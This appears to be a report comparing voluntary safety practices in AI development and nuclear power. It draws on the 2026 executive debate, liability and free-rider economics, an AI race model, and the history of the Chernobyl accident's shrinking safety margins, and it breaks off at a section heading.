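# Will industry adopt safety practices without regulation? Evidence from nuclear power, Chernobyl and AI developers

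## The question and what would count as an answer

A company that runs a hazardous technology can take safety precautions on its own, agree on them with its competitors, or wait until a government requires them. Economists, accident investigators and historians have long disagreed about what precautions an industry will take when nobody can compel it. Much of their evidence comes from nuclear power, because a reactor accident can harm people far from the plant, an idle reactor costs its owner money every day, and investigators have studied the industry's failures in unusual detail, above all the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. In the 2020s the same disagreement has arisen over the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and still write most of their own safety rules.

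### The dispute

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, urged his industry to improve its models more slowly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly disagreed three days later. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports his argument that every lab already has reason to train its models safely. Zuckerberg said that a lab that neglects alignment (the work of making a model do what people intend) "will fall behind", because trust is starting to distinguish one model from another, and that a lab whose model does harm faces "significant" liability. He pointed to Meta's decision earlier in the year to delay its Muse agent and strengthen the agent's security, which Meta made without first asking other companies to do the same. *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports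 a similar argument that week from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. He said a company should hold a product back until it is confident in it, and that no new law is needed to require this because "the market forces are already there".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had endorsed Amodei's call within hours, gave a different kind of reason. In Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein*, he objects to companies that promise to be responsible only if others are, and wants the public to trust the industry to do the right thing "because it's the right thing". His argument appeals to the industry's character, so evidence about incentives cannot settle it.

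An older version of the market argument is that even a selfish owner has reason to be careful, because one disaster could ruin the company responsible and drag its competitors down too. Nuclear power is the usual example. A 2025 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, cites a statistical analysis that associates the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, with a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide. The article also says that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. Both figures are correlations, and reactors were also becoming much more expensive to build in those years. But *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that promoters of nuclear power were already well aware in the mid-1950s that an accident could destroy the industry or set it back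 many years. They also worried that strict rules would frighten off investors.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, accepts that a disaster could ruin the industry. In Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, he predicts that after an AI disaster on that scale people would say "shut it down", and the trillions of dollars invested would go to waste. But he does not think this prospect restrains anyone enough. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him from a summit in New Delhi. He believes each head of a main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove its head. So the two camps can agree about how much damage a disaster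 would do. They disagree about whether that damage, which is uncertain and falls partly on everyone else, influences company leaders as much as a competitor's launch next month.

In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, an interview from early 2026, Russell also says that the leading chief executives admit the risk in private and tell him they wish they could stop. He says one of them found the scenarios so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", since that would get governments to regulate. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports that Russell told him the same story in a podcast interview some months later, adding that the executive did not expect any government to step in sooner. Russell's account is first-hand, but he has not named the executive and he campaigns for regulation himself. At most, the story establishes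 what one company head believed. That executive may have been too pessimistic about governments, since Gilman also reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model three days after its release because of the model's capacity for cyberattack, with no disaster to prompt the order. Officials lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

A middle position is that companies can regulate themselves as long as legislatures and courts put pressure on them. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford describes two ways this can work. First, a company that makes a public promise knows that breaking it may bring outrage and then legislation. This implicit threat can make self-regulation more than a "fig leaf", but only while governments and the public pay attention. Second, judges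 deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so once a precaution becomes common, a company that skips it is more likely to lose a lawsuit. Wildeford cites the precedent of aviation, in which airlines adopted technical standards through their associations and the government later built its regulations on them. He doubts that AI leaves time for such slow progress, and expects binding rules to be needed soon.

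Some objections to regulation don't address this report's question, which is whether companies will be careful without it. Fortune (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks objects to what he calls "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He argues that models would have to wait for approval and that the United States would handicap itself against China. He may be right about both effects.

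### Terms

This report uses four terms that a haulage firm can illustrate. Suppose a lorry's brake pads become dangerous when they wear down to two millimetres, and the firm replaces them at four. The difference is a **safety margin**, the distance an operator keeps, at some cost, between normal operation and the point where harm begins. If the firm chose the four-millimetre rule itself, the rule is a **voluntary standard**, a safety practice that an organisation adopts or promises without a legal duty to do so. If the law sets a minimum thickness and an inspector can punish the firm for breaching it, that minimum is a **mandate**, a safety requirement set by law or by a regulator that can punish a breach. **Self-regulation** means rules that an industry sets, checks and enforces on its own members, as when a hauliers' association sends its own mechanics to inspect members' lorries and expels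 firms that ignore the rule.

**Production pressure** is pressure to put output, speed or lower cost ahead of safety, as when a dispatcher tells a driver to skip the workshop in the week before Christmas. It often comes from competitors, but it can also come from owners or from a state plan, as it did at Chernobyl, where the operator had no competitors.

A promise that one company makes, interprets and checks alone is, strictly speaking, a voluntary standard, although people often call it "self-regulation". The difference between a voluntary standard and a mandate matters just as much. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell compares voluntary standards to motor-racing marshals who wave a flag to ask drivers to slow down. He wants instead "a barrier across the track", which a developer may pass only after demonstrating that its system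 is safe, as the makers of aeroplanes and medicines already must.

### Adopted, kept, checkable

People in this dispute often cite evidence for one claim as if it proved another. It is easy to show that a haulage firm has *adopted* a practice, such as replacing brake pads at four millimetres, because the rule is in its manual. Showing that the firm has *kept* the practice takes evidence from times when following it is expensive, such as the week before Christmas, because what a firm does when a precaution costs nothing tells us little about what it will do then. Practices also differ in whether they are *checkable*. Customers cannot see brake pads, so they cannot tell that a firm is letting them wear to three millimetres until a lorry fails to stop.

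Zuckerberg's example, the Muse delay, is some evidence that a company once kept to a precaution that put it at a disadvantage. Outsiders have to trust the company's account of how large the disadvantage was and whether security was the only reason for the delay. Google adopted a precaution but didn't keep it. Wildeford recounts that it pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then withdrew the pledge in 2025, citing competition. Google did this openly, so outsiders could at least see that the practice had ended.

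Nuclear power offers a less obvious case. In 1968, Walker and Wellock report, most American plants released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity that federal limits allowed in liquids and less than 1 per cent of what the limits allowed in gases. On its face that is an industry going far beyond its legal duty. But the plants met the limits easily, so their record says little about precautions that hurt. When the government proposed in June 1971 to cut the permissible levels by a factor of about 100, industry representatives protested. A utility could be well inside the old limit and still object to a binding one close to its own performance. (Radiation-protection professionals protested too, so money need not have been the only objection.)

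The most useful cases are those in which a firm faced a real cost for keeping a safety practice, could have dropped it without legal penalty, and left a record that outsiders could examine. Cases where the firm kept the practice support Zuckerberg's side of the argument, and cases where it dropped the practice support Russell's.

### How the United States oversees its reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, oversees civilian reactors in the United States, and nobody may run one without its licence. Under the two-step procedure that Congress set in 1954, a utility first obtained a construction permit based on a safety analysis. It received a licence to load fuel and begin operation only after the regulator determined that the finished plant met the safety requirements. After Three Mile Island, the NRC expanded its inspection programme to station at least two inspectors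 at each plant site. It can fine an operator, suspend or revoke a licence, and order a reactor to shut down. It can also delay the whole industry, as it did after Three Mile Island, when it granted no new operating licences until February 1980. The operators also inspect one another through their own organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The NRC began work in January 1975 as one of two successors to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC's history shows why a government agency should not automatically count as a check. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for both promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from it, on top of its weapons programme. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, feared in 1955 that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". When a group of utilities applied in 1956 to build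 an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, the AEC granted the construction permit even though its own panel of outside safety experts had reservations. A critic later compared the AEC's dual role to letting the fox guard the henhouse. In 1974 Congress split the agency and left regulation to the NRC alone.

Walker and Wellock, who wrote as NRC historians, are fairly critical of the AEC, but they credit its regulatory staff with imposing requirements against the industry's wishes. In June 1971, for example, after failed tests had raised doubts about emergency cooling systems, the AEC limited the heat that a reactor could generate. This mandatory safety margin would force some utilities to run their plants at lower temperatures and so produce less power.

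### Why the evidence is hard to read

Counting severe accidents is a poor way to judge a particular owner's safety because they are so rare. Suppose an owner neglects a reactor until the yearly chance of a severe accident rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The reactor still has about a 97 per cent chance of running for thirty years without one, compared with 99.7 per cent before. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence that the owner has maintained the safety margin.

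Calculation has been an imperfect substitute. In 1972 the AEC commissioned Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to estimate the probability of a severe reactor accident. He used fault-tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. His final report, in October 1975, found the risks very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or aeroplane crashes. Critics replied that he had missed many paths to a major accident, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the report's executive summary. Two months later, about half the core at Three Mile Island melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the result. Regulators and industry had been preparing mainly for large pipe breaks.

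The other difficulty is that almost every hazardous industry has always been subject to some law, so researchers rarely see what firms do without legal constraints. This is true of AI too. Wildeford describes how federal regulators used a 1991 statute on automated phone calls to impose a $6 million fine on a political consultant who had cloned President Biden's voice. In 2025, California passed a law on the most capable AI models.

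The history of cooling towers shows how hard it can be to separate voluntary adoption from legal pressure. In the 1960s American nuclear plants returned warm water to rivers and lakes, where it threatened fish. Utilities resisted installing cooling equipment, which cost money and reduced the electricity they could sell, and the AEC maintained that it had no authority over any hazard except radiation. Yet by 1971 most of the nuclear plants under construction or planned on inland waterways included cooling systems. Congress had meanwhile given the AEC the missing authority, but Walker and Wellock give more weight to the utilities' own decision that paying for towers was better than facing lawsuits, delays to new plants or the loss of public esteem. The first two of these pressures depended on the law, because the lawsuits went through the courts and the AEC could withhold a plant's licence.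 Only the concern for public esteem could have worked without the law, and this episode doesn't show whether it would have been enough to get the towers built.

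## Economic theory: when a firm pays for safety without being made to

Economists usually treat a safety precaution as a purchase, which a firm makes only if it expects the precaution to save it more than it costs. On this view, a trucking firm that replaces brake pads early isn't necessarily more conscientious than one that wears them down. It may have more to lose from a crash. Much of the theory concerns why a firm can expect to lose much less from an accident than society as a whole does, and what besides a mandate could supply the missing incentive.

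### Courts or inspectors

Lawsuits are the obvious alternative to a mandate. A firm that must compensate the people it injures has a reason to be careful without an official telling it how. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

Shavell compares liability with regulation on four factors. The first is who knows more about the risk. A firm usually knows its own equipment better than an official does, which favours letting the firm choose its precautions and making it pay for mistakes. A government agency may know more if understanding the risk takes expensive research. The second factor is whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do. The third is whether anyone would sue. A cancer that appears twenty years after a release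 of radiation looks like any other cancer, so the victim may never find out whom to blame. The fourth is the cost of running each system. Courts cost money mainly after someone has been harmed, while inspectors must be paid every year, even to visit firms that would have been careful anyway.

Shavell concluded that societies use lawsuits and regulation fairly sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulating activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Reactors belong in the regulated group because an owner could not pay for the worst accident and many victims could not prove their case. Nor is it clear that the industry understood the risks enough better than its regulator to justify relying on lawsuits. Before Three Mile Island, both were preparing mainly for the wrong kind of accident. A firm that underestimates a risk will spend too little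 on preventing it, even if it expects to pay for all the damage.

### The liability gap

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court awards "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way. The other $70,000 is the **liability gap**, the part of the harm that the party causing it will never pay because its assets or its legal liability are limited. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

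Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *L* the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the total *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible, which happens when one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by one dollar. But a firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. If it is risk-neutral, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead and spends less on care. If its assets are small enough, it spends nothing. A legal cap on damages has the same effect as limited assets, and American law sets one for reactor accidents.

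The gap also affects what firms decide to build. Shavell's utility may build a plant it would not have built if it had to pay for all the harm the plant could cause, and a rule requiring more care at the finished plant comes too late to change that decision.

Shavell found that the problem is smaller when the law punishes only negligence. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, so taking care only reduces the chance that it will have to pay. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so it has a stronger reason to take that care. But a firm with small enough assets will still find negligence cheaper.

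An insurer can pay damages that a firm cannot, but the parties whose assets fall furthest short of the damage they could cause have the least reason to insure. The man with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of his premium on damages he would never have paid himself. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. When they cannot, it weakens the incentive to take care. An insurer can easily check that a plant has installed a pump, but has more difficulty judging how well the plant trains its operators, an example Shavell gave in 1986. This is a problem for nuclear power, since the operators at Three Mile Island misread what was happening to their reactor.

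### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a safety margin costs a firm $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a severe accident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. An accident would do $100 billion of harm. The firm would lose $5 billion, which is all it has. Its rivals would lose $50 billion through cancelled orders and stricter rules, and the public would bear the remaining $45 billion. The margin's yearly value to each group is that group's loss multiplied by the 0.9-percentage-point fall in risk.

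| Whose losses count | Loss in an accident | Yearly value of the margin | Value minus the $200m cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | $5bn | $45m | −$155m |
| The whole industry, including the firm | $55bn | $495m | +$295m |
| Society as a whole | $100bn | $900m | +$700m |

The firm skips the margin even if its managers know and believe all these numbers. A negligence rule barely changes the result. If the whole $5 billion is damages and the margin counts as proper care, keeping the margin saves the firm $50 million a year in expected payments instead of $45 million, still far less than $200 million.

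A firm would buy this margin voluntarily only if it stood to lose more than about $22 billion. Zuckerberg's point about "significant" liability therefore has some force for a very rich company. A firm with $30 billion at stake would buy the margin, even though it could not pay for all the damage from an accident. But the threshold rises with the cost of the precaution. If the margin cost $600 million a year, society would still gain from it, but a firm would need about $67 billion at stake before it would pay. In practice nobody knows the probabilities this precisely, so a company with $30 billion at stake can easily persuade itself that the margin isn't worth buying.

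### Shared fate and the free rider

When people say that one disaster could ruin an industry, they have in mind losses like the rivals' $50 billion in the example. Management scholars use the term **shared fate** when one firm's accident damages every firm in the industry. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects evidence of this. When one pharmaceutical company recalled a drug, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company that issued the recall. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, an executive at the oil company Amoco complained that "we were doing fine until Exxon spilled all that oil".

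Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett explained this in 2002 with the idea of a "reputation commons", which Barnett and King summarise. Outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they judge the whole industry by its latest failure. Governments can also treat all firms alike. The United States charged every chemical producer a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which of them had contributed. If outsiders could judge each firm by its own conduct, the firms would not share a reputation.

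The word "commons" comes from shared pasture and fisheries, where each user keeps the whole gain from taking more and bears only part of the damage. Suppose the industry in the worked example has eleven identical firms, and each loses $5 billion whenever any one of them has an accident. If all eleven keep the margin, each pays $200 million a year and avoids $495 million in expected losses. But any one firm can drop its own margin, gain a net $155 million a year, and still get the $450 million of protection that the other ten provide. Such a firm is a **free rider**, because it benefits from the industry's good name without paying for the safety behind it. All eleven have the same incentive, and if they all drop the margin, each ends up $295 million a year worse off than if all had kept it.

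This weakens the old argument that fear of a common disaster keeps firms careful. A shared risk gives a firm a strong reason to want its *rivals* to be careful, but adds nothing to its reason for being careful itself. It can also give firms a reason to set up a body that polices them all. In the example, that body must threaten each firm with an expected penalty of more than $155 million a year. If its inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fine must exceed $310 million. An advantage of inspecting before an accident, whoever does it, is that the firm can afford a fine of this size, whereas no court could collect $100 billion from it afterwards.

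Scholars have long disagreed about whether rivals will create such a body. In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson and the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that voluntary agreements should not arise, because each member would have reason to defect. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom then documented fishing communities and users of forests and groundwater whose voluntary agreements had lasted. They succeeded where they could negotiate common rules, observe one another and enforce what they had agreed. Barnett and King also mention hotel owners at Niagara Falls who agreed to limit development to protect the view.

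Safety margins meet Ostrom's conditions less easily. Everyone at Niagara can see a new hotel, but a rival cannot see from outside that a plant has postponed its maintenance. Enforcement is also difficult, because antitrust law often forbids an industry body from controlling or punishing its members, and a member that dislikes the rules can leave. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, notes that free riding can lead firms to quit such bodies and eventually cause the bodies to collapse. In the worked example, a firm would resign rather than keep the margin unless membership were worth more than $155 million a year to it.

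One way to make membership valuable is to reserve some of the reputational benefit for members. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, model voluntary environmental programmes as clubs whose badge benefits only the firms that join. They find that the public gains most when many firms take part, but existing members may prefer to keep the club small because a badge that every firm carries no longer distinguishes them.

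An industry body can also rely on outside pressure. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King reports that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaigning organisations. The more successful ones often use third-party audits, in which an outside body checks a firm's claims. If King is right, the industry body need not impose the $310 million penalty itself, as long as members believe that someone else will impose a similar one.

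Even a perfectly disciplined industry would adopt less safety than the public needs. The margin is worth $495 million a year to the eleven firms together, so they would unanimously reject a version that costs $600 million, even though it is worth $900 million to society. Self-regulation can deal with free riding, but no firm would count the $45 billion of harm to the public among its own costs.

### When the prize goes to the first

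In the cases so far, a firm that drops a precaution only saves money, but in a race it may also improve its chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

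A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team minds losing to a safe rival as much as it minds a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

The simplest version has *n* teams, none of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, the teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 −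 μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them.

The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* at 1 and μ at 2, which means that differences in capability can matter twice as much as giving up all safety, they produce these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
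|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk in this model, but it reduces the risk in the version where teams know only their own capability, provided μ is large enough. Only weak teams gamble with safety in that version, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

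More surprisingly, the teams in the model are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that learns it is weak has reason to cut precautions, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. This result gives no reason to keep safety records private, because the information in question is about capability, and the teams' safety choices in the model are not secrets that an audit could expose.

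The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner and no customers, courts or regulators. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. If safety work improved the product enough to make up for half of that loss, each unit of safety would lower a team's score by only half a unit. In the model this is equivalent to doubling μ, and the risk with five uninformed teams falls from 60 to 20 per cent. If it made up for three-fifths of the loss, those teams would choose complete safety. Zuckerberg claims in effect that the improvement more than makes up for the loss, while Russell thinks that careful labs fall behind. They disagree partly about the size of this fraction, which the model takes as given.

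### When safety pays for itself

The firm in the worked example needs another $155 million a year before it will keep the margin, and some of that can come from its ordinary business. The maintenance that makes a severe accident less likely may also prevent unplanned shutdowns. If it prevents $160 million a year in lost output, the firm will pay for it without being required to. This incentive is strongest for faults that show up in daily operation. An emergency cooling system that is never needed brings in no revenue, and some precautions reduce output directly, as the AEC's limits on reactor heat threatened to do in 1971.

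Customers may pay extra for safety if they can recognise it, but they care most about harm to themselves. A company that buys an AI model will notice if the model ruins its accounts. It has much less reason to notice, or to switch supplier, if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Zuckerberg's argument about trust is therefore strongest for failures that harm the customer. Employees can often see what customers cannot. A firm that depends on scarce engineers may keep a precaution because losing them would cost more than keeping it, but only while those engineers have better employers to move to.

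Courts and insurers can also reward care that no statute requires. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, accept that competition pushes AI companies to neglect safety, but argue that careful documentation can give a responsible developer an advantage by reducing its exposure to lawsuits. They point out that American courts don't always accept common practice as a defence. In 1932 a court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell below the required standard of care, even though most tugboats carried none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A developer could therefore lose a case for ignoring a voluntary standard that its competitors ignore too.

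Kierans and colleagues also cite research which found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they govern themselves beyond the legal minimum. This is more hopeful than the race model, but it rests on legal precedent and comparisons with other industries rather than a calculation of what competing firms would do. Nuclear operators also work under a regulator that can close them down, so their experience doesn't show what insurers and courts would achieve alone. The liability gap also remains, because even a developer that documents everything can lose no more than its assets.

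Firms may also adopt precautions in the hope of avoiding or influencing a law. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* accepts that lower costs and environmentally minded customers explain some voluntary environmental action, but attributes most of it to firms' dealings with regulators. It cites Alcoa, an aluminium producer that had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 per cent from their 1990 level. The cut would be worth more to Alcoa if a future law on emissions permits gave credit for past reductions. Firms can free ride here too, because a firm that spends $200 million a year to keep a law away also protects every competitor that spends nothing.

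## Accident investigation: Chernobyl

Economic models of safety usually assume a firm with owners, rivals and a court that might make it pay for an accident. The organisations that designed and ran the Chernobyl reactors belonged to the Soviet state and had no rivals. The state had given them detailed safety rules, but they still gave up safety margins, and investigators later traced many of these decisions in written records.

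The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), first reported on the accident in September 1986. Its report, INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet scientists had told a meeting in Vienna the month before, and put most of the blame on the reactor's operators. In 1991 a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, an engineer at the state's nuclear regulator, contradicted much of INSAG-1. INSAG included the commission's findings as an annex to its revised report, INSAG-7, which the IAEA published as *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

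### How the reactor worked

In the light-water reactors common in the West, water carries heat away from the uranium fuel and slows down the neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium atoms much more readily than fast ones, so if the water boils away, the chain reaction dies out. The Chernobyl reactors belonged to a Soviet type called the RBMK, in which a huge block of graphite slowed the neutrons. Water ran through about 1,660 tubes in the graphite to carry off the heat, and it absorbed some neutrons on the way. If that water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite went on slowing them. More steam could therefore mean more power, which boiled more water (Muellner 2019, *Three Decades after Chernobyl*). Engineers call steam bubbles "voids". Reactivity is the tendency of a chain reaction to grow, and a reactor that gains reactivity as steam replaces water has a *positive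 void coefficient*.

Physicists measure such gains in reactivity against β, the small share of neutrons that the fuel releases with a delay. The delay gives people and machines time to control a reactor. If reactivity rises by more than one β, the chain reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that if all the water in the core turned to steam, reactivity would first rise by about 2β and then fall below zero, so the reactor would shut itself down. According to the IAEA annex, calculations from 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave a rise of about 5β instead.

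Operators controlled the reactor with 211 rods, most of which they lowered into the core from above. Each rod had a long section that absorbed neutrons and slowed the chain reaction. Below this absorber, most rods had a length of graphite, which kept water out of the channel when the absorber was up and so made the rod more effective when it came down. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water below it. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed this water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so lowering the rod at first sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. Engineers call this "positive scram" (a scram is an emergency shutdown). The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in because they had to push through water in narrow channels.

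The danger depended on how many rods were up at the same time. Operators tracked this with the *operating reactivity margin*, which expresses the absorber still in the core as an equivalent number of rods. The commission reports calculations, made after the accident, of how an emergency shutdown would have changed reactivity at different margins. At about 30 rods, it would have cut reactivity strongly. At 15 rods, it would have removed less than one β in the first six seconds, and at 7 rods it would have *added* reactivity for the first eight seconds.

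The operating rules required staff to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15, but did not explain that the emergency system depended on it. The operators thought the limit was meant to keep power even across a very large core. To check the margin, they had to consult a computer about 50 metres from the control desk, which took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low.

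### The night of 26 April 1986

The accident happened during a safety test. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need about a minute to start, and the designers proposed to run the cooling pumps in the meantime from a turbine as it spun down. The commission thought this arrangement should have been tested before commercial operation, but the authorities put Unit 4 into service in December 1983 without a test. A trial at Unit 3 in 1982 had shown that the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough, and engineers tried again in 1984 and 1985. When the accident happened, more than two years after Unit 4 started up, its staff were still trying to demonstrate a safety feature that its design relied on.

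The operators began to reduce power shortly after 01:00 on 25 April. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test plan required, but the controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked them to postpone the test. The cooling system stayed disconnected for the 11 hours until the accident, and for most of that time the reactor ran at about half power.

The operators resumed at 23:10. At 00:28, as the operator switched from one automatic control system to another, the reactor's heat output fell from about 500 megawatts to about 30. The test plan called for at least 700. The core was also filling with xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a reduction in power. To compensate, the operators raised more rods. By about 01:00 they had brought the reactor back to 200 megawatts, and they decided to run the test at that power. They then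 started two extra cooling pumps, as planned. With so little power and so much flow, the water entered the core only about 3°C below boiling point, so even a small rise in power could fill the lower core with steam. The margin had fallen to 8 rods, but nobody in the control room knew, because engineers only calculated the figure after the accident, from magnetic tapes.

The test began at 01:23:04. The commission found that no instrument reading over the next half minute required the staff to intervene. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the commission could not establish why. Steinberg later told Nuclear Engineering International that the shift supervisor had ordered a shutdown because the test was complete.

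Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms showed that power had passed 530 megawatts and was rising too fast. Calculations suggest that after about 6.5 seconds it had reached 31 times its starting level, or 64 times on slightly different assumptions about the state of the core. Fuel disintegrated and tubes burst. The space around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst tubes, and the pressure from several more lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate. The rods jammed about half-way down. The control engineer's log for 01:24 records "severe shocks" and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

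Parts of this sequence are disputed. INSAG thought that the slowing pumps had probably added some reactivity first, but was not certain what started the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who designed the test and was in the control room, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the flow of water had fallen by only 10 per cent and that the automatic regulator could cope with the effect. The institute that designed the reactor agreed that the rods had shifted power towards the bottom of the core, but calculated that this alone would not have destroyed the fuel. Dyatlov and the institute both had reputations to defend. The disagreement matters less for judging how well the reactor was protected, because, according to INSAG, a failed pump or a burst tube could have set off almost the same accident.

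### How the safety margins shrank

The reactor that exploded had fewer emergency rods and shorter absorbers than its designers had first planned. The IAEA annex gives the following figures.

| | 1965 draft | Technical design (1967) | First reactors as built | Unit 4 as built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control rods | 212 | 179 | 179 | 211 |
| Of these, emergency rods | 68 | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| Absorber length on most rods | 7 m | 6 m | 5 m | 5 m |
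| Fuel enrichment | 2% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2% |

A 5-metre absorber could not cover the full height of the 7-metre core, and in some conditions a layer of core only 0.7 metres high could sustain a chain reaction by itself. The emergency rods moved no faster than the other rods, and operators could easily convert one into an ordinary control rod.

The commission does not give a reason for each of these reductions, so the table alone doesn't prove that the designers were saving money. The total number of rods also rose again for later reactors, and in 1976 the authorities decided to use richer fuel to make the RBMK more stable.

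The motive for allowing a high void coefficient is clearer. A new RBMK core contained around 200 additional absorbers, fixed among the fuel, which kept the coefficient slightly negative. As the fuel aged, the designers allowed operators to remove these absorbers and leave the fuel in longer, so that each load produced more energy. At Chernobyl Unit 1, the effect on reactivity of losing all the water went from −0.16β with 215 absorbers to +4.9β with 39. Unit 4 had one left when it exploded. The commission attributes the high coefficient to "a desire to attain large fuel burnups", which it equates with economic efficiency.

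Output also took priority in the design of the emergency system. The designers wrote that an RBMK might supply a large share of a region's electricity, which made it "unacceptable" to drop rods quickly at every emergency signal. They designed the system to lower the power in a controlled way instead, and reserved dropping every rod for a total loss of electricity at the plant. Their concern had some basis, because the sudden loss of a large power station can black out a region. But the commission objected that the designers had judged an emergency system by how well it served the grid. It found similar reasoning behind the protection against low water. Automatic switching between two trip levels could have shut the reactor down during ordinary disturbances, so the designers had an operator switch between them with a key.

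Production pressure from the state plan also affected the choice of reactor, putting speed ahead of cost. Planners had compared three types for Chernobyl, and the RBMK ranked worst on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries approved a gas-cooled design in 1968 but switched to the RBMK the next year because its equipment was easier to obtain. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear power quickly to free oil and gas for export, and could not mass-produce the heavy steel vessels that the RBMK's main alternative needed.

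### Rules without an enforcer

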